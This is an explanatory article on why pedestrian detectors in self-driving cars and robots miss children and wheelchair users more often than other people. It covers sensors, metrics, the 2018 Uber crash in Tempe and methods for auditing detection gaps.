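# Failures to detect children, wheelchair users and other atypical people in self-driving cars and robots

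## How a machine detects a person, and the ways it can fail

Self-driving cars, delivery robots and household robots must detect people in order to avoid them. They do this with a detector, which is software that marks where people or objects are in sensor data and gives each mark a score. Nearly all detectors are now neural networks trained on labelled examples. Researchers have found that some detectors miss certain people, children most of all, more often than others. A person is atypical for a given detector if their size, shape, movement, skin tone or clothing is rare in the data it was trained on. Seven-year-olds, for example, are atypical for many detectors because few appear in the training images, even though they are common on most streets.

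Two kinds of system on the road depend on detectors. An automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions, with no human expected to take over. Automatic emergency braking is a driver-assistance function that brakes a human-driven car when a collision is imminent. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), the engineering standard for these terms, leaves emergency braking out of its levels of driving automation altogether, because the function intervenes only for a moment and the human remains the driver. (The standard's own category of automated driving systems is slightly wider than the one above. It takes in Level 3, where a human must drive after an alert; robotaxis are Level 4.)

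If emergency braking misses a pedestrian, an attentive driver may still stop, but a robotaxi has no driver to do so. Emergency braking is far more common than robotaxis, however. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, described it as standard on almost all light vehicles in a press release of November 24, 2026, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. NHTSA also proposed delaying a stricter performance rule for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. Preliminary tests on model-year 2025 vehicles had shown that current systems struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light.

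### What cameras, lidar and radar contribute

Cameras record colour, texture and outline, which help software tell a person from a post, but they need light, and software has to infer distance from their images. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, which gives a cloud of points at measured distances, by day or night. Radar does much the same with radio waves. It usually shows shape in less detail than lidar, but it measures speed directly and works better in rain, fog and snow.

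Waymo (2026) describes a typical division of work among the sensors on its sixth-generation robotaxis. Its 17-megapixel cameras capture detail, short-range lidar adds accurate distances to the camera images when people are close by, and lidar and radar fill in where a camera's view is limited. Engineers call combining these data streams sensor fusion. Waymo (2021) said its previous generation's lidar could reach up to 300 metres, enough to pick out a pedestrian a city block away on a moonless night. Both are the developer's descriptions of its own product, and neither gives a miss rate for any group of people.

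The effect of sensor choice depends on the object being detected. *nuScenes* (2019), which introduced a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore, compared a lidar detector with a camera detector using average precision, a score out of 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. The lidar detector scored higher on pedestrians, 59.7 to 37.0, but only 1.1 on bicycles against the camera's 24.5, because thin objects send back few laser pulses. The camera detector's training also gave extra weight to rare classes, so the sensor does not explain the whole difference. Both detectors are long out of date, and newer lidar puts more points on a bicycle frame, but the frame's thinness still limits how many.

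A second sensor helps most when it fails for a different reason from the first. For example, darkness doesn't affect lidar, so lidar can help when a road is too dark for a camera. Lidar helps less with a small child far down the road, because the child fills few pixels in the camera image and also returns few laser points.

### Boxes, overlap and misses

A detector working on images outputs rectangles, known as detection boxes, each with a class such as "person" and a confidence score. To grade it, human annotators first draw their own boxes around the people in a set of test images. A comparison of the two sets then decides who counts as found. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, an audit of eight pedestrian detectors, use the standard test:

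overlap = area the two boxes share ÷ total area they cover together

If the overlap exceeds 50%, the person counts as detected; otherwise the person counts as missed. The miss rate is then the share of people actually present whom the detector fails to mark:

miss rate = 1 − TP ÷ (TP + FN) = people missed ÷ people present

where TP, true positives, is the number of people found and FN, false negatives, the number missed.

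The same error in a box's position is more likely to fail the overlap test when the person is small. Suppose the hand-drawn box around a child is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector draws a box of the same size 15 pixels too far to one side. The boxes share 2,500 pixels and together cover 5,500, an overlap of 45%, so the child counts as missed. With the same 15-pixel error on an adult whose box measures 80 by 200, the overlap is 68%, and the adult easily counts as detected.

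A benchmark can record a miss even when the car has evidence that somebody is there, for example when the box is slightly out of place. A single box drawn around a parent and child may fail the test for the child but still give the car good reason to brake for both. A box can also pass the test on a flat image while the software puts the person at the wrong distance.

### The confidence threshold

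Detectors produce many uncertain detections, and developers discard those with confidence scores below a chosen threshold. The threshold affects how many people the machine finds and how often it stops when nobody is there.

Suppose ten people enter a car's path during a day of test driving, and the car stops for every detection its software keeps. Six adults get scores between 0.76 and 0.95, a seventh adult gets 0.62, a child 0.55 and a wheelchair user 0.34. The detector misses the tenth person, who is wearing a bulky costume. It also wrongly marks five things as people: a poster (0.58), a postbox (0.41), a shadow (0.37), a bin (0.33) and a reflection (0.31). The numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical.

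| Threshold | People found, of 10 | Miss rate | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6 | 40% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 20% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 10% | 5 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 finds the wheelchair user but adds four false stops, each of which annoys passengers and risks a rear-end collision. No threshold finds the person in the costume, because the detector made no mark for them. A score of 0.34 means a 34% chance that a person is there only if the detector is well calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often it is right at each score.

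### One person, from radar echo to brakes

After detecting an object, the software must classify it, track it, predict where it will go, and then brake or steer. One of the best-documented examples of this process is from the evening of March 18, 2018, when a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with a developmental automated driving system struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes what the software did, to the fraction of a second.

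Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at 44 mph. That was early enough to stop, because stopping from that speed takes a little over 40 metres within the limits Uber had set on automatic braking.

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. It first labelled her a vehicle, then "other" (an unknown object), then a vehicle again. It switched between those two labels several times before briefly labelling her a bicycle.

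This would have mattered less if the later stages had depended less on the label. Tracking links detections over time into one moving object with a position and a speed, but Uber's software ignored an object's past positions whenever its class changed. Each time the woman's label changed, the software treated her as an object that had just appeared.

A self-driving system predicts an object's path from its class and its tracked history. Uber's software generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, and it treated an object classed as "other" as stationary. It therefore predicted that a woman walking across the road would either stay still or travel along the neighbouring lane. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, neither prediction put her in the car's path.

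The software then placed her partly in the SUV's lane and planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it predicted that her path would be directly in front of the car, too late to steer around her. Avoiding her now required harder braking than Uber's limits allowed. In such an emergency, the system was designed to withhold braking for one second so that the software could verify the hazard or the test operator could take over. Uber told investigators it added this delay because it was concerned about false alarms. After that second, the system sounded an alert and began a plan to slow the car gradually. The operator, who had been looking down, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

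The Volvo's own emergency braking might have done better, but Uber disabled it whenever the automated driving system was in control. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The factory system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

### Five failures and their remedies

Four of the five failures that can occur along the chain happened in the case of the woman in Tempe. The one that did not is the most obvious, no detection at all. When no sensor produces a mark, the later stages have nothing to work on, and fixing this requires better sensors, better training data or a lower threshold. Failing those, the car must drive slowly where people may be out of view. Waymo says its cars do this on blind curves.

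When a machine detects a person but misclassifies them, it has the person's position but the wrong label. Developers can train a better classifier, and they can also make the system depend less on the label, for instance by treating any unidentified moving object near the road as a possible person. The second approach seems safer for atypical people because developers do not have to foresee every shape a person can take.

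A track is lost when the software fails to keep a person's history, which can happen even when most individual detections are good. If detections of the person are intermittent, or if the software restarts the track, it has no reliable estimate of the person's speed and so can't reliably predict where they are heading. Trackers can keep an object's history through gaps in detection and changes of label, and Uber changed its software after the crash to keep that history.

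Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, points out that a moving car captures the same pedestrian in many successive images and so has more than one chance to detect them, so it is fair not to read a miss rate from still images as a collision rate. But the chances are not independent, because a child whom the detector misses for being small is nearly as small a tenth of a second later.

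The software can detect, classify and track a person correctly but still predict the wrong path. To fix this, developers need recordings of how different people move, or a planner that allows for several possible paths at once; more photographs of standing pedestrians won't help. In *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023) note that wheelchair users, cyclists and people on electric scooters look, move and make decisions differently from walkers, so having too few of them in the data can harm both detection and prediction.

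Finally, the machine can perceive correctly and still respond inadequately. In the last 1.2 seconds at Tempe, the software had detected an object on a collision course but withheld braking. A better detector would not fix this kind of failure, because the fault is in the rule for how to respond. Uber also changed that rule, so that its cars would brake as hard as the limits allowed even when braking could only make a collision less severe.

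A developer who treats every such crash as a detection problem will collect more images and may leave the actual fault unfixed. The audits by Li and colleagues and by Brandão test only the first stage of the process, whether a detector draws a good enough box on a still image.

### Three reasons a detector misses an atypical person

Fernández Llorca and colleagues labelled more than 90,000 people in six widely used driving datasets. On average, about 1% were children under 14, and the highest share in any dataset was 2.7%. Less than 1% were wheelchair users. For comparison, Brandão cites an estimate that 18% of the French population was aged 14 or under in 2018, and adds that children are often in school when the cameras are recording. The true share of children in the datasets may be a little higher than 1%, because the team labelled only people who appeared large enough in the image to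 judge, which probably excluded children more often than adults.

Rarity in the training data is one reason detectors miss atypical people, but often not the only one. The known remedy for rarity is to collect more examples or give the existing ones more weight in training. Children would be harder to detect even in a balanced dataset, because they are small and a small bounding box holds less information. Li and colleagues found that the people their detectors missed tended to have small boxes, as children do. Sharper cameras, denser lidar or a lower speed would help with this problem more than extra training images would. Brandão tried to separate the two causes by testing detectors only on people who were near the camera and mostly unobstructed. The detectors still did worse on children, which suggests that size is not the whole explanation, although a child is smaller than an adult even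 close up.

A detector can also miss people because their shape is unusual. Someone bending down, sitting in a wheelchair or wearing a wide costume may lack the upright outline that the detector has learned to associate with people, even when they are large, close and in full view. More training examples help with shapes that developers can anticipate, such as a person in a wheelchair. Developers cannot anticipate every costume and posture, so a car or robot also needs a way to stop for obstacles that its software cannot identify.

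## Measuring whether a detector misses some people more often

To find out whether a detector misses some people more often, an auditor chooses the groups to compare, collects images, and labels the people in them. The auditor then runs the detector, computes each group's miss rate, tests whether the difference could be due to chance, and looks for its cause. The arithmetic is simple, but deciding who should appear in the test images and how to label them is harder.

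### Choosing groups and finding images

Auditors usually compare groups they can recognise in a photograph. Li and colleagues compared men with women, adults with children, and lighter-skinned people with darker-skinned people. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) compared postures, such as legs together and legs apart, and viewing angles. Auditors should choose the groups before they see any results, because searching through enough groups will turn up a gap by chance.

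The easiest test images to get come from driving datasets in which someone has already drawn boxes around the people. Li and colleagues used four of these datasets. The images show real streets but few atypical people. Of the 20,115 people with age labels, 591 were children. The European images included so few people with dark skin that the team did not compare skin tones in them. An auditor must also avoid images that the detector was trained on, since it will do unusually well on those.

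An auditor who has too few images of a group can collect more. *PMMA* (2026) introduced more than 28,000 annotated images for testing how well detectors find people who use mobility aids. Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, took unusual care over consent. Their dataset has 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people, who agreed to this use, were paid, and reported their own age, pronouns, ancestry and skin tone. The team bought 28,703 pictures for about $308,500 and kept just over a third, so each published picture cost about $30, not counting about $450,000 in fixed costs. Even so, dividing the dataset by all four attributes gives 1,234 groups with a median of nine images each.

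The dataset can't be used to measure how often a detector misses children, because everyone in it is between 18 and 75. It is also little help with wheelchair users. To protect privacy, the team published participants' answers about disability only as totals, so an outside auditor cannot compute a miss rate for disabled participants. The participants also tend to be close to the camera and in the middle of the frame, which makes them easier to detect than most people on a street.

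### Labelling people by appearance

Nobody can ask the passers-by in a driving dataset how old they are, so annotators judge from the picture. In the audit by Li and colleagues, two annotators labelled each person's age and gender independently, and an arbitrator helped them settle disagreements. The team then measured how well the two had agreed before arbitration, using Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

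Raw agreement overstates how consistent annotators are when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators each mark 5% of people as children. If they assigned the labels at random, they would still agree about 90.5% of the time. If they agree 96% of the time, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only 0.58, or "moderate" on the usual scale. Li and colleagues reported values between 0.80 and 0.93, which are in or just below the top band, "almost perfect".

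Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, hired three online workers to judge each person's skin tone in their larger set of images. The workers could also answer "unknown" or "not a person", and the researchers kept a label only if at least two workers agreed. Of 4,979 people, 3,513 received a usable skin-tone label. An "unknown" option is useful because annotators would otherwise have to guess, but the people it removes are probably the ones in poor light or partly out of view.

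A high kappa means that the annotators agree, but they can agree on the wrong label. Two annotators may both take a tall 13-year-old for an adult, or a person in shadow for someone with darker skin. Many disabilities, such as deafness, are invisible in a photograph. Annotators who judge age partly by height may also put the smallest people in the child group, which would make children look harder to detect than they are.

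A detector works only from appearance, so perceived age is a reasonable label for testing whether it misses people who look like children. But to find out whether disabled people in general are at greater risk, an auditor has to ask people about themselves. Most benchmarks still use perceived traits as labels. *FACET* (2023) has 32,000 images labelled for perceived age, gender and skin tone, and *WIDER-FAIR* (Moussi, Ronval and colleagues, 2026) has faces labelled by perceived ethnicity and sex.

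### Labelling with software

About 1% of the people in the driving datasets that Fernández Llorca and colleagues labelled are children. At that rate, annotators must look at about 10,000 people to find 100 children. A vision-language model such as CLIP can do the first pass, because it scores how well a caption fits a picture. An auditor can crop out each person, compare the crop with captions such as "a child" and "an adult", and keep the caption that scores higher. Gannamaneni (2023), in *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta Data Generation in AD Datasets*, tried CLIP on driving images and added a step to suppress noise in CLIP's labels. Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite FAIR-PED (2025), a pipeline by Khoshkdahan, Kjär and Flohr for auditing pedestrian detectors with CLIP.

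An auditor should first check the labelling software on pictures with known labels. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) did this with 1,832 computer-generated faces. CLIP, the labelling software, gave the right race 95.3% of the time and the right gender 99.9% of the time. Pedestrians in street images are smaller and less clear than those faces. Even 95% accuracy can be too low when a group is rare.

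Suppose 10,000 people include 100 children, the detector misses 30% of children and 10% of adults, and the software labels 95% of each group correctly. The software will label 95 children and 495 adults as children. The detector's miss rate for those 590 people is about 13%, so the measured gap between children and adults is about 3 points instead of the true 20. Reviewers can correct this with little work by checking the 590 by hand, instead of all 10,000, and then checking a sample of the people labeled as adults to estimate how many children the software overlooked.

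The software's errors can also vary with the picture. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) found that brightening an image lowered estimated ages by 0.8 to 1.8 years, so an auditor who compares day with night could be comparing people of different ages. The paper's method also gave no usable age estimate for the youngest children. Xiang and colleagues found that CLIP often got people's gender wrong when their hairstyle did not fit the stereotype.

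Posture is easier to label automatically. Khoshkdahan and colleagues used a dataset in which people's joints were already marked, and calculated from the joint angles whether a person's knees or elbows were bent. This gave them posture labels for 194,909 people.

### People the audit leaves out

Li and colleagues labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and mostly or fully visible, a common restriction known as the "reasonable subset". Wilson and colleagues required a box of at least 10,000 pixels, the area of a 100-by-100 square, after finding that even the same annotator gave different answers about the same small picture on separate occasions.

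Unreliable labels are a good reason to exclude people from a test, but small and partly hidden people are also the ones detectors are most likely to miss. Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors and found that, on average, miss rates were 21 percentage points higher when an ankle, knee or hip was out of view, as when someone stands behind a parked car, and 5 points higher when an eye, an ear or the nose was out of view.

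A cut-off in pixels also treats children and adults differently. Suppose the cut-off is 50 pixels and a 1.75-metre adult appears that tall at 70 metres from the camera. A 1.1-metre child reaches 50 pixels only at 44 metres. Between those distances, the audit includes adults but drops every child of that height, so the remaining children are closer, on average, and easier to detect. A car going somewhat faster than the one in the Tempe crash would have to detect the child in that range to stop in time.

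An auditor can reduce the problem in several ways. If lidar recorded each person's distance, the auditor can set the cut-off by distance. In video, annotators can label a person when the car is close and carry the label back to earlier frames. In staged tests, the auditor knows who is present at every distance. At the least, the auditor can publish one combined miss rate for everyone left out, because counting a missed person does not require knowing their age.

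### Computing the gap and the ratio

The auditor next runs the detector with the same settings for everyone, preferably those it will use on the road. The confidence threshold can greatly change the result. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that YOLOv12-X, a general-purpose detector, missed people standing with their legs together more often than people with their legs apart. The difference was 4.6 points when they kept every detection and 15.7 points when they kept only those scoring at least 0.75. The overlap rule can also change the result. Wilson and colleagues found a difference in average precision between two skin-tone groups of less than 1 point when they required 50% overlap, but 11 points when they required 75%.

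The miss-rate gap is one group's miss rate minus another's, in percentage points. The ratio is one miss rate divided by the other. They can rank detectors in opposite orders, as in these figures from Li and colleagues:

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 30 points | 3.1 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21 points | 5.2 |

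RetinaNet has the larger gap between the miss rates for children and adults, but Cascade R-CNN has the larger ratio. Dividing detection rates instead of miss rates makes RetinaNet look worse again, because it detects children 0.65 times as often as adults, compared with 0.77 times for Cascade R-CNN. The gap is the better guide to harm because it gives the number of extra people missed per hundred. The ratio of miss rates is more useful when miss rates are low. A detector that misses 0.1% of adults and 0.5% of children has a gap of only 0.4 percentage points, but it misses children five times as often.

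Neither number is enough without the miss rates. Cascade R-CNN has a worse ratio than RetinaNet, but it misses a much smaller share of children.

Auditors cannot compute a similar gap for false detections, because when a detector marks a postbox as a person, there is no person whose group they could record.

### Testing whether the gap could be luck

Li and colleagues used the two-proportion z-test, which compares the gap with the variation that chance alone would produce:

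z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of people, and p the miss rate for both groups together. Suppose a detector misses 30 of 200 children (15%) and 200 of 2,000 adults (10%). Then z is 2.2, and if the true miss rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 3% of the time. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when that figure is below 5%, which corresponds to a z above 1.96 or below −1.96.

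The test assumes that each person is an independent trial, so an auditor who counts ten frames of the same child as ten children will overstate the certainty of the result. Running many tests also raises the chance of a false positive. The audit by Li and colleagues used eight detectors and four datasets, which gives 32 comparisons for each pair of groups. At a 5% significance threshold, one or two of these will probably look significant even if no gap exists. Xiang and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests.

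In very large samples almost any gap is significant. With 100,000 people in each group, miss rates of 10.0% and 10.4% give a z of about 3. Khoshkdahan and colleagues therefore also reported Cohen's h, a measure of the size of a difference that does not grow with the sample:

h = 2 arcsin√p₁ − 2 arcsin√p₂

By convention, a Cohen's h of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Miss rates of 10.0% and 10.4% give an h of about 0.01. By this measure the two detectors in the table are nearly equal, at 0.68 for RetinaNet and 0.63 for Cascade R-CNN. But h is a poor guide when miss rates are low. An increase from 0.1% to 0.5% gives an h of only 0.08, less than half the value for a small difference, but a fleet that meets millions of pedestrians would miss thousands more of them.

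### How many people the audit needs

Suppose an auditor tests a detector on 100 children and it misses 10. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 100), or about 6 points, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 4% to 16%.

Comparing two groups takes more people. The number depends on the gap the auditor wants to be able to find and on the test's power, which is the chance of finding that gap if it exists. For 80% power and the usual 5% significance level:

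people per group ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

| True miss rates | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | about 200 |
| 10% and 15% | about 680 |
| 10% and 12.5% | about 2,500 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 |

Adding more adults to a sample only partly compensates for having too few children. To tell a 10% miss rate from a 15% one, an auditor would need about 400 children, even with an unlimited number of adults. The night-time EuroCity images that Li and colleagues used contain 68 children.

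Wilson and colleagues had 387 people with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin in their validation set. Using a more cautious formula, they estimated that they would need about 12,000 and 4,000, respectively, to confirm a 5-point difference in average precision.

A small audit that finds no significant gap is very weak evidence that no gap exists. If a detector misses 15 of 100 children and 10 of 100 adults, the difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from −4 to +14 percentage points. An auditor should publish that interval, since readers can easily mistake "no significant difference" for "no difference".

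### Looking for the cause

A real gap may still have little to do with the group itself. Suppose an audit produces these invented results:

| | Walking adults missed | Wheelchair users missed |
|---|---|---|
| Near the car | 40 of 800 (5%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |
| Far from the car | 60 of 200 (30%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |
| Everyone | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |

The detector misses wheelchair users twice as often overall, but only because more of them were far away. At any given distance, it misses them no more often. Splitting the data into distance bands like this is called stratifying. The auditor could instead match each wheelchair user with a walking adult at a similar distance, in similar light and equally unobstructed, and compare the two people in each pair.

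Controlling for image size needs more care than controlling for distance, because children are smaller than adults. Matching on distance compares a child with an adult standing in the same place. If an auditor matches on height in pixels instead, a child at 44 metres might be compared with an adult at 70. This can show whether the detector has trouble with children beyond their size, but it removes the disadvantage of being small, which children really have on the street. An auditor who reports only the size-matched gap will therefore make the detector look safer for children than it is.

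Stratifying can also reveal a gap that the average hides. Li and colleagues found that detectors missed women 1.2 percentage points more often than men overall, which was not significant. The difference was 0.1 points by day but 3.4 points at night, when it was significant for six of the eight detectors. However, stratifying soon leaves too few people in each band. When Wilson and colleagues separated day from night, they had only 15 people with darker skin in the night images.

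A miss can have many possible causes, so auditors can use statistical models to find which features of a picture predict one. Xiang and colleagues did this after tests on their dataset and on *FACET* produced opposite results about which skin tones detectors find more easily. For one detector, Faster R-CNN, an important factor was how many of a person's joints were visible. Among images with many visible joints, they found no significant difference by skin tone.

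Simulation lets an auditor change the person in a scene and keep everything else the same. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) used simulated street scenes alongside real images and found disparities that a limited dataset could not have revealed. Image generators allow a similar test with real photographs. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) paired 374 real photographs of faces with edited versions and had five people evaluate the pairs. An auditor could make similar pairs of street scenes, with an adult in one and a child in the other.

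Both methods can lack realism. Li and colleagues chose not to use generated images because such images can look unnatural, and a detector may miss a simulated child because of the rendering. An auditor can check for this by running the detector on real and simulated people of the same kind, at the same distances and in the same light, and comparing the miss rates.

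## The evidence on children

Researchers have repeatedly found that camera-based detectors miss children more often than they miss adults. The two main audits, by Brandão in 2019 and later by Li and colleagues, tested detectors that are now old, and their estimates of the gap differ greatly. Newer research covers lidar and sensor fusion but mostly measures something other than a miss rate.

### An early audit with about 41 children

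A public benchmark had already released the output of 33 detection methods on the INRIA Person Dataset, a collection of photographs of streets and other urban scenes. Brandão labelled 589 people in those photographs as children or adults and used the released output to work out how often each method missed each group. About 7% of the people, or roughly 41, were children.

On average, the miss rate was 4 percentage points higher for children than for adults. (The paper prints this as "0.04 percentage points", but 0.04 is a fraction.) The miss rate was higher for children with 27 of the 33 methods, including all 24 with miss rates below 30%. Among those 24, the average gap was 7 points.

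All 24 methods were tested on the same 41 children, so their agreement is not decisive. A gap of 7 points amounts to about three children, and a few difficult photographs could have produced it. Brandão's significance test does not rule this out, because it compared miss rates across methods. It shows that the methods tended to do worse on these children, but not that they would do worse on others. Brandão also did all the labelling alone, and the photographs did not come from driving.

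### Eight detectors and 591 children

Li and colleagues had much more data, with 19,524 adults and 591 children in images from car cameras. They tested four general object detectors (the first four in the table) and four designed to detect pedestrians.

| Detector | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 29.8 | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 30.0 | 3.1 |
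| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 20.8 | 5.0 |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 21.4 | 5.2 |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 16.9 | 1.5 |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 12.7 | 1.3 |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 13.0 | 1.4 |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 16.6 | 1.4 |
| Average | 23.75% | 43.89% | 20.1 | 1.8 |

The team compared children with adults for each detector on each of four datasets. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 comparisons, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Faster R-CNN, one of the two most accurate detectors, missed 5.24% of adults and 26.06% of children, about five times the rate. The figure for children is based on a sample of 591 and has a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

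The general detectors missed far fewer people than the pedestrian-specific ones, but their miss rates differed more between children and adults. Even so, Faster R-CNN, a general detector, had a lower miss rate for children than any of the four pedestrian-specific detectors had for adults.

At night, the average miss rate rose to 37.72% for adults and 63.20% for children. The gap was 22.5 points by day and 25.5 at night. The overall gap was smaller than either, at 20.1 points, because about one in eight of the children appeared in night images, compared with about a quarter of the adults. The children were more often in good light, which lowered their overall miss rate relative to the adults'. If the same share of children as of adults had appeared at night, the overall gap would have been about 23 points.

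The evidence that darkness itself widens the gap is weaker. The percentages Li and colleagues report imply that only 71 children appeared at night. With so few, the miss rate for children has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points for most detectors, which is much larger than a 3-point change.

The results for rain are even less certain, because they rest on 20 children. Three of the pedestrian-specific detectors no longer had a significant age gap in the rain, and Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce the bias slightly. But the gap for one of the three, PRNet, was slightly larger in the rain than in dry weather (21.7 points against 20.4), and it lost significance only because there were so few children.

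### Newer detectors and lidar

Researchers can't repeat these comparisons on most driving datasets without adding labels. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which introduced a detector for young pedestrians, notes that traditional datasets lack age labels. The nuScenes dataset labels children separately, but *SemLT3D* (2026) points out that its standard test merges them with adults into one pedestrian class. A developer can report an excellent pedestrian score without knowing how well the detector works on children. Datasets that have a class for children also define it differently. Brandão counts people who have not reached puberty, whereas *Comparison Of Deep Object Detectors On A New Vulnerable Pedestrian Dataset* (2022) counts everyone from 1 to 16. Including adult-sized teenagers would probably make any gap in detection between children and adults look smaller.

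In *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Late-Fusion*, Ma, Peri and colleagues (2023) retrained detectors on all 18 nuScenes classes, with "child" and "adult" as separate classes. Their revised paper includes detectors published as recently as 2026. The scores below are average precision, out of 100.

| Detector | Sensors | Adults | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer | Camera | 50.3 | 3.9 |
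| CenterPoint | Lidar | 86.9 | 0.1 |
| CMT | Camera and lidar | 87.7 | 4.7 |
| Late fusion, by Ma and colleagues | Camera and lidar | 89.2 | 32.1 |

CCF, a camera-and-lidar detector from 2026, did little better than CMT. Within 30 metres of the car, it scored 88.8 on adults and 8.1 on children.

These very low scores reflect mislabelled children as well as missed ones. A detector that put a perfect box around every child but labelled each one "adult" would score zero on children. Ma and colleagues found that detectors most often confuse rare kinds of pedestrian with adults, so mislabelling probably accounts for much of the difference. They also computed a more lenient score, which does not penalise labelling an adult as a child, but their definition still gives no credit for a child labelled "adult". This score therefore can't separate missed children from mislabelled ones either.

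The results include recall, the share of objects found, only for all pedestrians together. It was 95.5% for CenterPoint and 91.2% for CMT. That is reassuring about pedestrians in general, but we can't work out from these results how often detectors using lidar miss children. If 1% of pedestrians are children, a detector could miss every child and still find 99% of pedestrians.

Mislabelling a child as an adult is much less dangerous than missing the child, since a car should stop for either. The label can still matter before anyone is in the car's path. According to the 2022 dataset paper, a child of five or six may act unpredictably even beside an adult, so a car needs to recognise the child early to control its speed.

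### Is it because children are small?

Li and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to size. They found that the boxes around children and the boxes that the detectors missed had similar distributions of height and width. Neither group contained boxes more than 400 pixels tall or 200 wide.

This shows only that size could explain the gap. A box 400 pixels tall is large enough to fit a great many adults. In the European street images that Khoshkdahan and colleagues used, nearly half of the pedestrians taller than 60 pixels were under 110. Li and colleagues did not compare children with adults of the same height in pixels, which would have isolated the effect of size.

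Other evidence, though, suggests that size matters. Ma and colleagues' late-fusion system scored 37.0 on children within 30 metres and 1.5 on children farther away, while its score for adults fell only from 90.2 to 63.9. It also scored three times as high on children who returned many lidar points as on those who returned few. *FOMO-3D* (2026), which combines lidar with large pretrained vision models, gives an example of a lidar-only detector missing an adult who appeared small in the scene and returned few points, as a child would at a shorter distance.

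### Is it because the data contain few children?

Brandão suggested that the best methods might have overfitted to the data, in which most people were adults. Li and colleagues randomly removed adults from their test images until only 20% remained, and the gap barely changed. For Faster R-CNN it stayed at 20.8 points. This shows that the large number of adults in the test did not create the gap. It does not test the effect of the training data, because the detectors had already been trained.

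A direct test would train the same detector twice, with the same number of images but more children the second time, and compare the miss rates. Li and colleagues could not do this because they used ready-made detectors. Brandão could compare methods trained on different datasets. For six methods trained on a combination of INRIA and Caltech, the miss rate was 10 percentage points higher for children than for adults, while for two trained on INRIA+ it was 8 points lower. But two methods is a very small sample, and the methods also differed in ways other than their training data.

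Police officers are a useful comparison because they are rare in nuScenes but as big as other adults. CMT scored 7.3 on police officers and 4.7 on children, but 34.4 on construction workers, who are more common in the data. People evidently don't have to be small for a detector to score very low on them. As with children, however, the low score may mean that CMT found the police officers but labelled them as ordinary adults. Rarity clearly hurts labelling, but the evidence that it makes detectors miss people altogether is weaker.

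### Is it because children move differently?

Children run, play and bend down to pick things up, and Brandão proposed that this variety makes them harder to detect. The posture results of Khoshkdahan and colleagues are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation. Averaged over eight detectors, the miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people standing with straight legs close together than for people whose legs were apart or bent, and 4.9 points higher for people with straight elbows than for people with a bent elbow. By these measures, a running child should be easier to detect than one standing still.

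The differences were nearly as large, or larger, when the team looked only at people more than 110 pixels tall, so posture matters apart from size. However, the images had no age labels, and the posture labels did not single out people who were crouching or bending over. A child picking up a ball could still be unusually hard to detect. The detectors' miss rate for people seen from the side, as a child crossing the road would be, was also 3.0 percentage points higher than for people facing the camera and 6.3 points higher than for people facing away.

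Children are also more easily hidden from view. A parked car that covers an adult to the waist may cover a small child completely. The two main audits largely omit this problem because they tested detection only of people who were mostly or fully visible.

Size is the best-supported of these explanations, and rarity probably contributes too. Neither audit can show how much of the gap each one causes.

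### Research detectors and real cars

A robotaxi company could reasonably object that these audits did not test its cars. They tested public research models, several of them many years old, on single camera images. A robotaxi also has lidar, radar and tracking, and it gets many chances to detect the same child.

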